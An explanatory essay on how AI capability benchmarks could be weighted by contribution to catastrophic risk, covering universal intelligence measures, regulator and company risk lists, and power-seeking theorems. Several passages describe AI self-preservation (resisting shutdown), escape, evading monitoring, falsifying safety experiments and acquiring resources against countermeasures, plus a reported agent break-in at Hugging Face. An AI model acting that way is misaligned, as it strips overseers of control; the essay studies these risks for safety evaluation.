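# Weighting AI Capability Tests by Their Contribution to Catastrophic Risk

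## What does it mean to weight the tasks in a test of AI capability?

A capability test for an artificial intelligence (AI) system, often called a benchmark, is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the system's attempts. Developers use these tests to compare systems, and some developers and regulators also use them to decide which systems need extra safeguards. Most tests combine the task results into a single score, so the tester has to give each task a weight, which is a number that sets how much the task counts.

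One proposal for safety testing is to weight each task by how much improvement on it adds to the chance or size of a catastrophe. Breaking into computer networks or doing AI research might then count heavily, and solving crosswords hardly at all. Far more commonly, testers weight all tasks equally, favour simple tasks, or set the weights by what people need done from day to day.

Whatever the convention, the arithmetic is nearly always a weighted sum:

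Score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is the system's result on one task and each w is that task's weight, with the weights usually adding up to 1. The tasks and their weights form a task distribution. If a tester drew tasks at random, with each task's weight as its chance of being drawn, the combined score would be the average result over many draws. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) define a general class of such measures, allowing any non-negative weights. They prove that, under weak technical conditions, each measure in the class equals performance in one particular environment, up to a constant factor, so choosing weights amounts to choosing one large test.

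Combining task scores into one total weights the tasks, even if the tester never writes down a weight. For example, if 150 of a test's 200 questions are arithmetic, a plain average gives arithmetic three quarters of the weight. A task's stated weight can also differ from its effect on the ranking. If every system scores 0.95 on a task, that task adds the same amount to every total, so it cannot change the ranking however heavily it is weighted.

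Equal weighting is also a choice, and its better advocates acknowledge this. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They derive ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human intelligence, and give each 10% of the score "to prioritize breadth". The psychological evidence supports the list of abilities but does not determine their weights. In its audit of the framework, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also distinguishes the theory's independent origin from later, AI-specific choices, including the weighting.

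Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, shows that equal weights can hide differences between systems. A system with 90% on processing speed and 0% on long-term memory storage earns 9 points from the pair, the same as it would with 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. Reynolds objects that the two failures are not alike, since a system that cannot retain anything new lacks something that general intelligence requires. One response is to change how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes the results of Hendrycks and colleagues and reports, beside the ordinary averages, a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together after raising each to the power of its weight. For an invented system that scores 0.9 on one task and 0.01 on another, the same equal weights give an ordinary average of 0.455 and a geometric mean of about 0.09.

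### Weighting by simplicity

Equal weights stop working once the list of tasks has no end, because infinitely many tasks cannot all have the same positive share. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ran into this problem when they set out to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, in their framework, is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward, so chess, a maze and a coin-guessing game all qualify. They include every environment that a computer program could describe, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's score is then:

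Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it, while a long random string needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

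The argument for giving simpler environments more weight comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They want a test that rewards agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations, and weighting environments by simplicity does this. A complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

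Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would score very low under this formula, because its one excellent result carries a tiny weight and it fails at nearly everything else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked would beat it. Legg and Hutter welcome this result, and it seems right for a measure of generality, but it is a problem for anyone worried about a system that is superb at one complicated and dangerous task, since that system could also score low.

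Legg and Hutter cap every environment's total reward at 1, so a disaster in one environment can lose an agent no more reward than a lost game in another. Only the weights could make the disaster count for more, and simplicity weights often make it count for less. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and hands over one for each "Yes", except that the thirteenth "Yes" gets the player shot. They call "Yes" the intelligent answer in that round, given what the player knows. The same game without the gun has a shorter description, so it gets more weight.

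### The reference machine

K also depends on the programming language, which is set by the reference machine, an idealised computer able to run any program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, which would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly. A machine resembling Prolog, which works with logical rules, would give more weight to rule-based environments.

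A standard theorem shows that switching machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits. But a 20-bit change in K changes a task's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter concede that the relative standing of agents can change with the machine, though they expect the effect to be minor among highly capable agents if the machines are simple.

Later work showed that the choice of reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reports a proof that for any environment, some reference machine makes every agent's score arbitrarily close to half its result in that environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the measure "entirely subjective" and explain how the weights can be rigged. For example, 99.9% of the weight could go to an environment in which one first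 action brings full reward forever and another brings none, with the remaining 0.1% spread over all environments as before. Every environment would still have some weight, so the scheme would meet the formal requirements, but an agent's first action would determine almost all of its score. Leike and Hutter also use related constructions to show that any computable strategy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, Hutter's own theoretical agent, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, although it gets the highest possible score on the reference machine used to define it.

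Nobody would choose these machines in good faith, and the results show what can happen rather than what usually does. Legg and Veness built a working test on a language of eight symbols, sampling programs at random, and expected the choice of machine to matter without ruining the test. Their formula is a plain average, and the weighting comes from shorter programs turning up more often in the sample. But the sensitivity doesn't come only from contrived examples. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via Ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 determine almost the whole score. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, blames the dependence on the machine on this overweighting of very small environments. Leike and Hutter argue that requiring a "natural" machine, for instance one that needs only a short program to translate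 to and from some standard machine, just moves the choice to the standard, and no agreed natural machine has emerged.

### Weighting by use

If the weights must depend on some outside judgement, it might as well be based on the world in which people will use the system. Legg and Veness remark that the best complex reference machine would resemble the real world, so that each challenge would count in proportion to the chance of meeting it. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) drops the commitment to simplicity and defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as expected performance under whatever distributions over environments and goals the tester supplies.

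An economic version could weight each task by its share of working hours or wages. Statisticians can observe these weights and others can check the figures, but they measure the wrong thing for safety purposes. Employers pay very few people to attack hospital networks, so that task would get almost no weight, and market prices leave out most of the harm to third parties. In their survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter discuss a proposal to score machines on a broad range of tasks, and say that deciding how important and relevant each task is is one of the most central problems in building an intelligence test.

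This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of weights can affect the results. Two models attempt four tasks, and three testers weight the tasks differently.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Simplicity weight | Everyday weight | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Office work | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| AI research | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1/8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
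| Hacking | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| **Combined score, A** | | | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| **Combined score, B** | | | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Under risk weights, model A gets 0.08 from office work, 0.08 from AI research and 0.10 from hacking, for a total of 0.26. Model B gets 0.06, 0.16 and 0.25, for a total of 0.47. The ranking reverses, although neither model has changed. Under equal weights, the models tie at 0.525.

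The weights in the simplicity column are as open to question as those in the other columns, because they depend on the choice of reference machine. They correspond to descriptions of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. If the machine's language instead described hacking in 1 bit, AI research in 2, and the puzzle and office work in 3 each, model B would lead by 0.50 to 0.36.

The ranking reverses because each model is ahead on some tasks. A third invented model with scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.6 would beat both under any set of weights. Weights can affect a decision even when they don't change the ranking. A rule requiring extra safeguards for any model scoring above 0.5 would cover both A and B under everyday weights but neither under risk weights, so a developer who changes the weights also has to reconsider the cutoff.

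### Capability, propensity, uplift and risk

Model B's score of 0.47 is neither a probability nor, by itself, a measure of danger. Capability is what a system can do when it is properly prompted, equipped and trying, whereas propensity is what it tends to do. Legg and Hutter's score combines the two because it records only the reward that an agent actually collects. Leike and Hutter note that earning the lowest possible score is as hard as earning the highest, since the lowest-scoring agent minimises reward perfectly and would score highest if the rewards were inverted. Definitions of AGI can also blur the distinction between capability and propensity. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* faults the ten-ability framework for leaving open whether prompted performance is enough.

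Uplift is the difference between how well an actor does with AI help and without it. Risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. It is usually summarized as expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, summed over the ways the harm could come about.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year attempt some attack, that each has a 1% chance of success, and that a success causes 1,000 units of harm. Expected harm is 200 units a year. If help from a model raises each group's chance to 4%, expected harm rises to 800, so the model adds 600. If the model helped only five of the groups and refused the rest, it would add 150. If freely available manuals had already raised every group's chance to 4%, and the model raised it no further, the same capability would give no uplift and add no expected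 harm.

A task's risk weight represents how much expected large-scale harm would rise if models performed better on the task. This depends on who would use the skill, what they can already do and how well others can defend themselves, so the weight cannot be determined from the task alone. For example, better network defences should lower the weight on hacking even if models' hacking ability stays the same.

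Anyone who proposes risk weights should explain what justifies the numbers, since neither simplicity nor wages can justify them and the quantities behind expected harm are mostly unobserved. They should also show whether the weights change any conclusion that a cruder score would have reached. In the four-task example, a fair amount of disagreement about the weights does not change the ranking. A tester who changes the risk weights to 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 still finds B ahead, by 0.51 to 0.45. If real systems were like the third model, which is better on every task, the ranking would not need risk weights.

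## Which capabilities do safety researchers and regulators single out, and why?

Researchers and regulators have mostly identified the AI capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe by writing lists. A list is a crude weighting that gives each capability on it a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero. Lists are easier to agree on than numbers, because people can accept that hacking matters without settling how much it matters compared with persuasion. The rules for choosing what goes on a list differ a good deal. Some people pick skills that would bring power to whoever has them, while others start from the worst harms and work back to the skills that could cause them. The companies that build AI also consider whether anyone can test for the skill.

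### Skills that bring power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how an AI system far better than humans at thinking could come to dominate the world. He gave an early list of six strategically relevant tasks: amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Hacking would let the system steal money and computing power, manipulation would let it recruit human supporters or persuade its keepers to release it, and economic productivity would bring wealth to spend on influence and hardware. The six are not quite equal, because he argued that a system able to amplify its own intelligence could use that skill to acquire the other five.

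Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines an AI system as having "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans on tasks that, done at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. He uses "power" to mean roughly the kind of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different goals. The system can consist of many smaller ones working together, but it has to come close to fully automating the tasks.

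Advanced capability is one of three conditions in his argument. The system must also make and carry out plans, and its model of the world must be good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. A highly capable hacking tool that makes no plans of its own would therefore not worry him in the same way.

Carlsmith concedes that the standard is imprecise and that the tasks that bring power can change with society and technology. He errs towards including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening, and doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

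The power rule misses harm that gives nobody lasting power. Suppose that a model helps someone with basic laboratory training make a known pathogen. The best human experts would outperform the model, and the person who releases the pathogen would gain no lasting power, so the model might not count as having advanced capabilities even if thousands of people die. Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems disempowering humanity, so this gap is a problem only for those who use his list to cover catastrophes in general.

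### Skills that lead to severe harm

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, start from the size of the harm. They consider risks on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the political order, arising from people misusing a model or from the model pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Their list has nine capabilities:

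- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, such as knowing whether a test is under way
- self-proliferation, which includes escaping from its environment, earning money and buying computing power to run other AI systems

Most of these are offensive skills, though some, like situational awareness, matter because they would help a system evade human oversight. The list omits generally useful skills such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though they may be relevant. One practical reason to leave out reading is that nearly every modern language model can do it, so testing for it would do little to help testers identify which models need safeguards. However, omitting these general skills gives them a weight of zero, even though almost every dangerous task depends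 on them.

They also exclude two kinds of risk. Tests of a model reveal less about structural risks, which depend on how AI interacts with wider social and economic forces. Ordinary tests of accuracy and reliability already address failures through incompetence, such as a model running an important system badly.

Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, and they note that a user or hired workers could supply a missing one. They suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities together would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. A weighted sum cannot express this rule, because a high score on persuasion would make up for a zero on planning.

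European regulators have settled on a shorter list. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
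- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must always assess these four risks and should also look for others. The weight of an unlisted risk is therefore undecided rather than zero.

The drafters selected risks by the nature of the harm. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Other features also count towards it, including how fast the harm happens, whether its effects cascade, how hard it is to reverse, and whether a few actors can cause disproportionate damage. Fraud that criminals could commit just as well with cheap, older models would not meet the first condition, however much it cost.

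Under the four risks, the European Commission lists fourteen capabilities as potential sources of risk. Some are familiar, such as offensive cyber skills and automating AI research. Others are generic, such as using tools and processing images and audio, whereas Shevlane and colleagues chose to leave out generic skills like these. The Commission also lists contextual factors, including the number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders. These are largely the same inputs used to estimate expected harm, but the Commission doesn't assign them numbers.

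Standard benchmarks give little weight to the skills on these lists. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, checked against human annotations, to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the Code's capabilities and propensities. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% tested unreliable performance. None of the questions covered evading oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

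The zeros partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out benchmarks of coding accuracy, and question-and-answer tests are a poor way to test whether a system can copy itself. Still, developers commonly report most of these benchmarks, and averaging them would give no weight to three capabilities that regulators single out.

The table compares the lists with the one OpenAI adopted in 2025. "Not separately" means that the skill has no heading of its own but could fall under a broader one.

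| Capability | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues | European Commission | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracked |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Not separately | Not separately | Yes | Yes | Tracked |
| AI research | Yes | Not separately | Yes | Under loss of control | Tracked |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acquiring resources | Yes | Not separately | Under self-proliferation | Not separately | Research only |

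### What the companies track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
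- Severe: the harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could have brought about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or cannot feasibly prevent it once it is under way.

Each tracked category has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The High threshold covers the case that Carlsmith's definition misses. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model and, for a Critical model, even during development.

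The fourth criterion compares each new model with a fixed baseline of 2021. If developers instead compared it with whatever AI was already available, each release might add only a little, and no single release would seem important. The fixed baseline avoids this, but it does not measure what one model adds today.

The second criterion is harder to defend as a guide to weights, because how easily a tester can measure a skill has nothing to do with how much harm the skill could do. For example, OpenAI places nuclear weapons among its Research Categories, which it studies but does not track in the same way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also points to physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. The barriers are a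 good reason for a lower weight, because they reduce the chance of success, but the secrecy only makes the weight more uncertain.

The two documents also set different thresholds for severe harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so a skill that could enable a $2 billion theft might count there but fall well short of the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*.

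The companies have dropped different categories. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, in 2023, but the 2025 version lists it in neither table. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in 2025. OpenAI's legal document covers all four of the EU's risks, including manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it.

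Anthropic still tests for cyber skills, but the results no longer trigger safeguards under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the companies' wording in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and found that version 2.2 of the policy described the ability to automate sophisticated cyber-attacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the category.

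OpenAI and Google DeepMind both kept the category but define it differently. OpenAI's High threshold describes what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", while Google DeepMind's requires enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

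Dropping a category can change which model scores higher overall. Suppose model C scores 0.2 on biology, 0.3 on hacking, 0.3 on AI research and 0.9 on persuasion, while model D scores 0.4 on all four. On a plain average, C leads by 0.425 to 0.4. Without persuasion, D leads by 0.4 to 0.27. The companies do not average scores, however. They require safeguards when a model reaches the threshold in any one category. If each threshold were 0.8, model C would need safeguards only while persuasion stayed on the list, because its other scores are all below 0.8.

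The frameworks have kept changing in 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of "critical capability levels" in September 2025, and an update to the same announcement adds a new kind, tracked capability levels, in certain domains from April 17, 2026. OpenAI began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August, after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The existing framework was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

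The breach combined hacking with agents acting on their own. The 2025 framework tracks cybersecurity but treats long-range autonomy only as a subject of research. OpenAI had already warned that a model with both skills might get around sandboxing and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

Another weakness of fixed lists is that developers tend to look only for what is already on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more in practice. But all of these rules give zero weight to a capability that nobody has thought of.

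### How much should AI research count?

AI research differs from the other capabilities on these lists because it does not cause harm directly. Anterola and colleagues base their thresholds for cyber and biological misuse on expected harm, but for AI research they use the observed rate of AI progress, because AI research has no single pathway to harm and could make many other risks worse.

The case for a high weight rests on those other risks. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of danger described by a workshop of 20 experts. As companies hand research over to AI agents, people may lose track of how new models work, and agents with the wrong goals could falsify safety experiments or plant flaws in code. Automated research could also speed up progress in weapons development and hacking, so that governments learn of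 new threats too late. A stolen or escaped model could keep improving.

The weight then depends mainly on how much automated research speeds up progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better hacking skills will add 20 units of expected harm a year once models acquire them. Automated research adds 20 units if it brings those skills forward by a year, and fewer than 2 if it brings them forward by a month.

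Clymer and colleagues call the routes to rapid self-improvement speculative and say the more dangerous of their two thresholds may never be crossed. To cross it, AI agents would have to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with limited computing power and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills.

Anterola and colleagues propose detecting a speed-up by measuring AI progress, working out its baseline trend and checking whether a new model breaks that trend. A break would appear only once progress has sped up, so developers also need earlier signs. Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code AI agents write on their own, and whether they can do tasks that take human researchers weeks. From the trend as of April 2025, they projected that by early 2027 agents might complete software tasks that take an expert a full working week.

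The share of the work that AI does is not enough to determine how much faster research has become. Suppose AI takes over a quarter of the work (an invented figure), the share of work equals the share of time, tasks are done one after another, and AI's part takes no time. Research would then go 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, times as fast. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. On the same assumptions, AI would have to take over 80% of the work to meet it. The real speed-up could be smaller, since supervision takes time, or larger, if agents run many useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried. Still, Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, which is a reason to give AI research substantial weight well before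 AI does 80% of the work.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is on all the researchers' lists and the EU's. Shevlane and colleagues list the ability to convince people to do things they would not otherwise do, including unethical acts. That could make other skills more dangerous. For example, a model that cannot handle laboratory equipment might talk somebody into doing the work. The European Commission is also concerned about personalised targeting, particularly over several exchanges and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

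The case against giving persuasion a high weight is partly that its contribution to catastrophic risk is hard to measure. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation risks. Testers could compare a model with skilled human persuaders on a task with a clear outcome, such as raising money for charity, but the result would not show how persuasion leads to a catastrophe. The ratio of their success rates would also not show how large the effect is. If canvassers persuaded 2 people in 100 to give and a model persuaded 6 (invented figures), the model would be three times as effective but would still fail to persuade 94 people in 100.

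Whether that matters depends on the target. The EU's definition covers both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. A campaign aimed at millions of voters could change a close election with a small average effect, although opponents would have time to respond. An AI's escape attempt might depend on persuading one engineer to hand over a password, and an average taken over ordinary members of the public is poor evidence of whether the AI could do that.

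OpenAI argues that it can address many manipulation risks better by monitoring how people use its models after release than by testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations run through its own products, where a campaign may only become visible across many accounts. Monitoring helps much less if somebody steals the model or a developer releases it for anyone to download. Even where monitoring works, it reduces the risk without showing that persuasive skill adds none. Persuasion should be among the weighted skills, probably with a lower weight than AI research until somebody can show how conversations lead to catastrophic harm.

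### Acquiring resources

Bostrom listed economic productivity separately, but later authors have mostly treated acquiring money and computing power as part of self-proliferation or loss of control. The argument for counting economic productivity is that money could buy a system almost anything else it needed, including hardware and human help. Clymer and colleagues describe AI agents that copy themselves onto the internet, acquire resources and keep improving, and that might not become extremely dangerous until months or years later.

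The argument against singling out the ability to make money is that most businesses want AI to do this. Plenty of people and companies are already rich, so wealth alone does not make a catastrophe possible. Testing for it could also count the same skill twice, because a model that raises money through ransomware already scores on hacking. OpenAI avoids this by defining autonomous replication and adaptation, the research category that includes acquiring resources, as causing severe harm without using any tracked capability. It previously tracked these skills under a broader category, model autonomy, but moved them because it thought the account of how they lead to harm was not mature enough.

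There is little direct evidence here. Evaluators have tested parts of self-replication, but the common benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined have no questions about it. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

A task score can also miss the feature that makes acquiring resources dangerous. Two models that each earn $10,000 a month from online work would get the same score on a test of earning, even if one paid the money into its operator's account and the other into an account that only the model could use. Yet only the second could keep buying computing power after its operator withdrew support. The top loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's legal document describes this danger more closely, since its examples include a model that can acquire resources "against active countermeasures". A test based on that description would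 give weight only to earnings that continue while people are trying to stop them.

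## Is general capability itself the dangerous thing?

The strongest argument against special weights starts from the fact that money and computing power help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at achieving goals in general should also be good at getting those resources. If a catastrophe would come from an AI system gaining power over people, and gaining power is a step towards nearly every goal, then the dangerous skills are part of general skill. Testers could then measure general capability and avoid the hard question of how much hacking should count compared with persuasion.

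The argument relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else, as most people pursue money.

### Omohundro's and Bostrom's versions

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he uses the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it can't play chess while switched off. It also has reasons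 to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and energy.

Omohundro expects advanced systems to reason like this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip and gaining nothing. A system able to modify itself would try to remove such inconsistencies, and would end up choosing the action with the best average result by its own values, weighting each possible result by its probability. Economists call this maximising expected utility.

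In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) frames the claim in terms of reasons rather than drives, because he thinks "drives" sounds too much like human urges. He lists five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals: surviving, keeping its final goals unchanged, improving its own thinking, developing better technology, and gaining more resources. He qualifies most of these. For example, an agent facing rivals of similar strength might not find it worthwhile to gather more resources, and an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own.

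Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end, which is close to what Legg and Hutter set out to measure. He also argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. On this account, a higher general score would be worrying because the agent would be both more likely to see that power is useful and better at getting it.

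### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaces the informal claim with a mathematical one. It uses models called Markov decision processes. In each state, the agent's action determines the probability of moving to each possible next state, and every state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

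For example, an agent might have to choose between two branches, one leading to a choice of three outcomes and the other to a single outcome. Only the outcomes carry rewards. We don't know what the agent values, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so an optimal agent takes the larger branch with probability 3/4. If that branch led to 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99/100.

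This result does not require random goals. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to an agent's four possible outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the 4 in the larger branch. Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of counting, which they compare to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function.

They define a state's power as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from that state:

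Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from state s. R(s), the reward for already being in s, is subtracted because the agent has no control over it. A reward's value is multiplied by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can choose among three permanent outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

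One state offers at least as many options as another if, after swapping the labels on some states, everything the agent could do from the second is also possible from the first. Turner and colleagues prove that in this case at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first state as favour the second. They also prove that agents maximising their average reward over unlimited time tend to end up in larger sets of possible final states. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so such agents would avoid it under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for instance, staying alive is better under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

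These results are weaker than the paper's title might suggest. The theorem guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favor the larger option as the smaller one, and the three-to-one margin is specific to the small case. Turner and colleagues also give an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

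### Objections and replies

One objection is that real systems are not optimal. Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman policies rarely are, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later extended the results by replacing optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a setting can point the same decision procedure at different outcomes. Any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes qualifies. This largely answers the objection, but the extended result still concerns what happens under most settings, and developers do not choose settings at random.

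The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that knowing how an agent would behave if its values were shuffled reveals little about how it will behave with the values it has. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffled versions of him that would commit a crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

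In the small case, suppose training reliably gives the single outcome, accepting shutdown, a reward of 0.9, while the other three rewards are still drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent accepts shutdown if all three draws fall below 0.9, which has a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. With 100 alternatives, the probability falls to about 0.003%, so on this model training hardly helps once an agent has enough options. Thorstad would reject the model because he thinks an agent able to learn human values would not assign rewards to harmful outcomes at random. If every harmful outcome had a reward below zero, the agent would accept shutdown no matter how many there were.

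The disagreement is mainly about how well training generalises. Thorstad discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they placed it where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand far more about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system will act. Agents built on much more capable language models have since broken into Hugging Face.

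Thorstad's other challenge to the counting argument is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Applied to the small case, it replaces the shutdown outcome with five harmless rooms where the agent can only count sheep. That leaves five harmless outcomes and three others, so the best of the eight is in the harmless branch with probability 5/8. If the counting argument works, developers could make agents safer by adding more rooms. But if it fails here because a sensible agent would value all the rooms about equally, then having many outcomes does not by itself make a branch attractive.

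A defender of the theorem could reply that, unlike the rooms, the outcomes available to a powerful agent differ in ways that matter for most goals. That seems right, but it is an assumption about what agents value, and the theorem was attractive because it appeared to need very few such assumptions.

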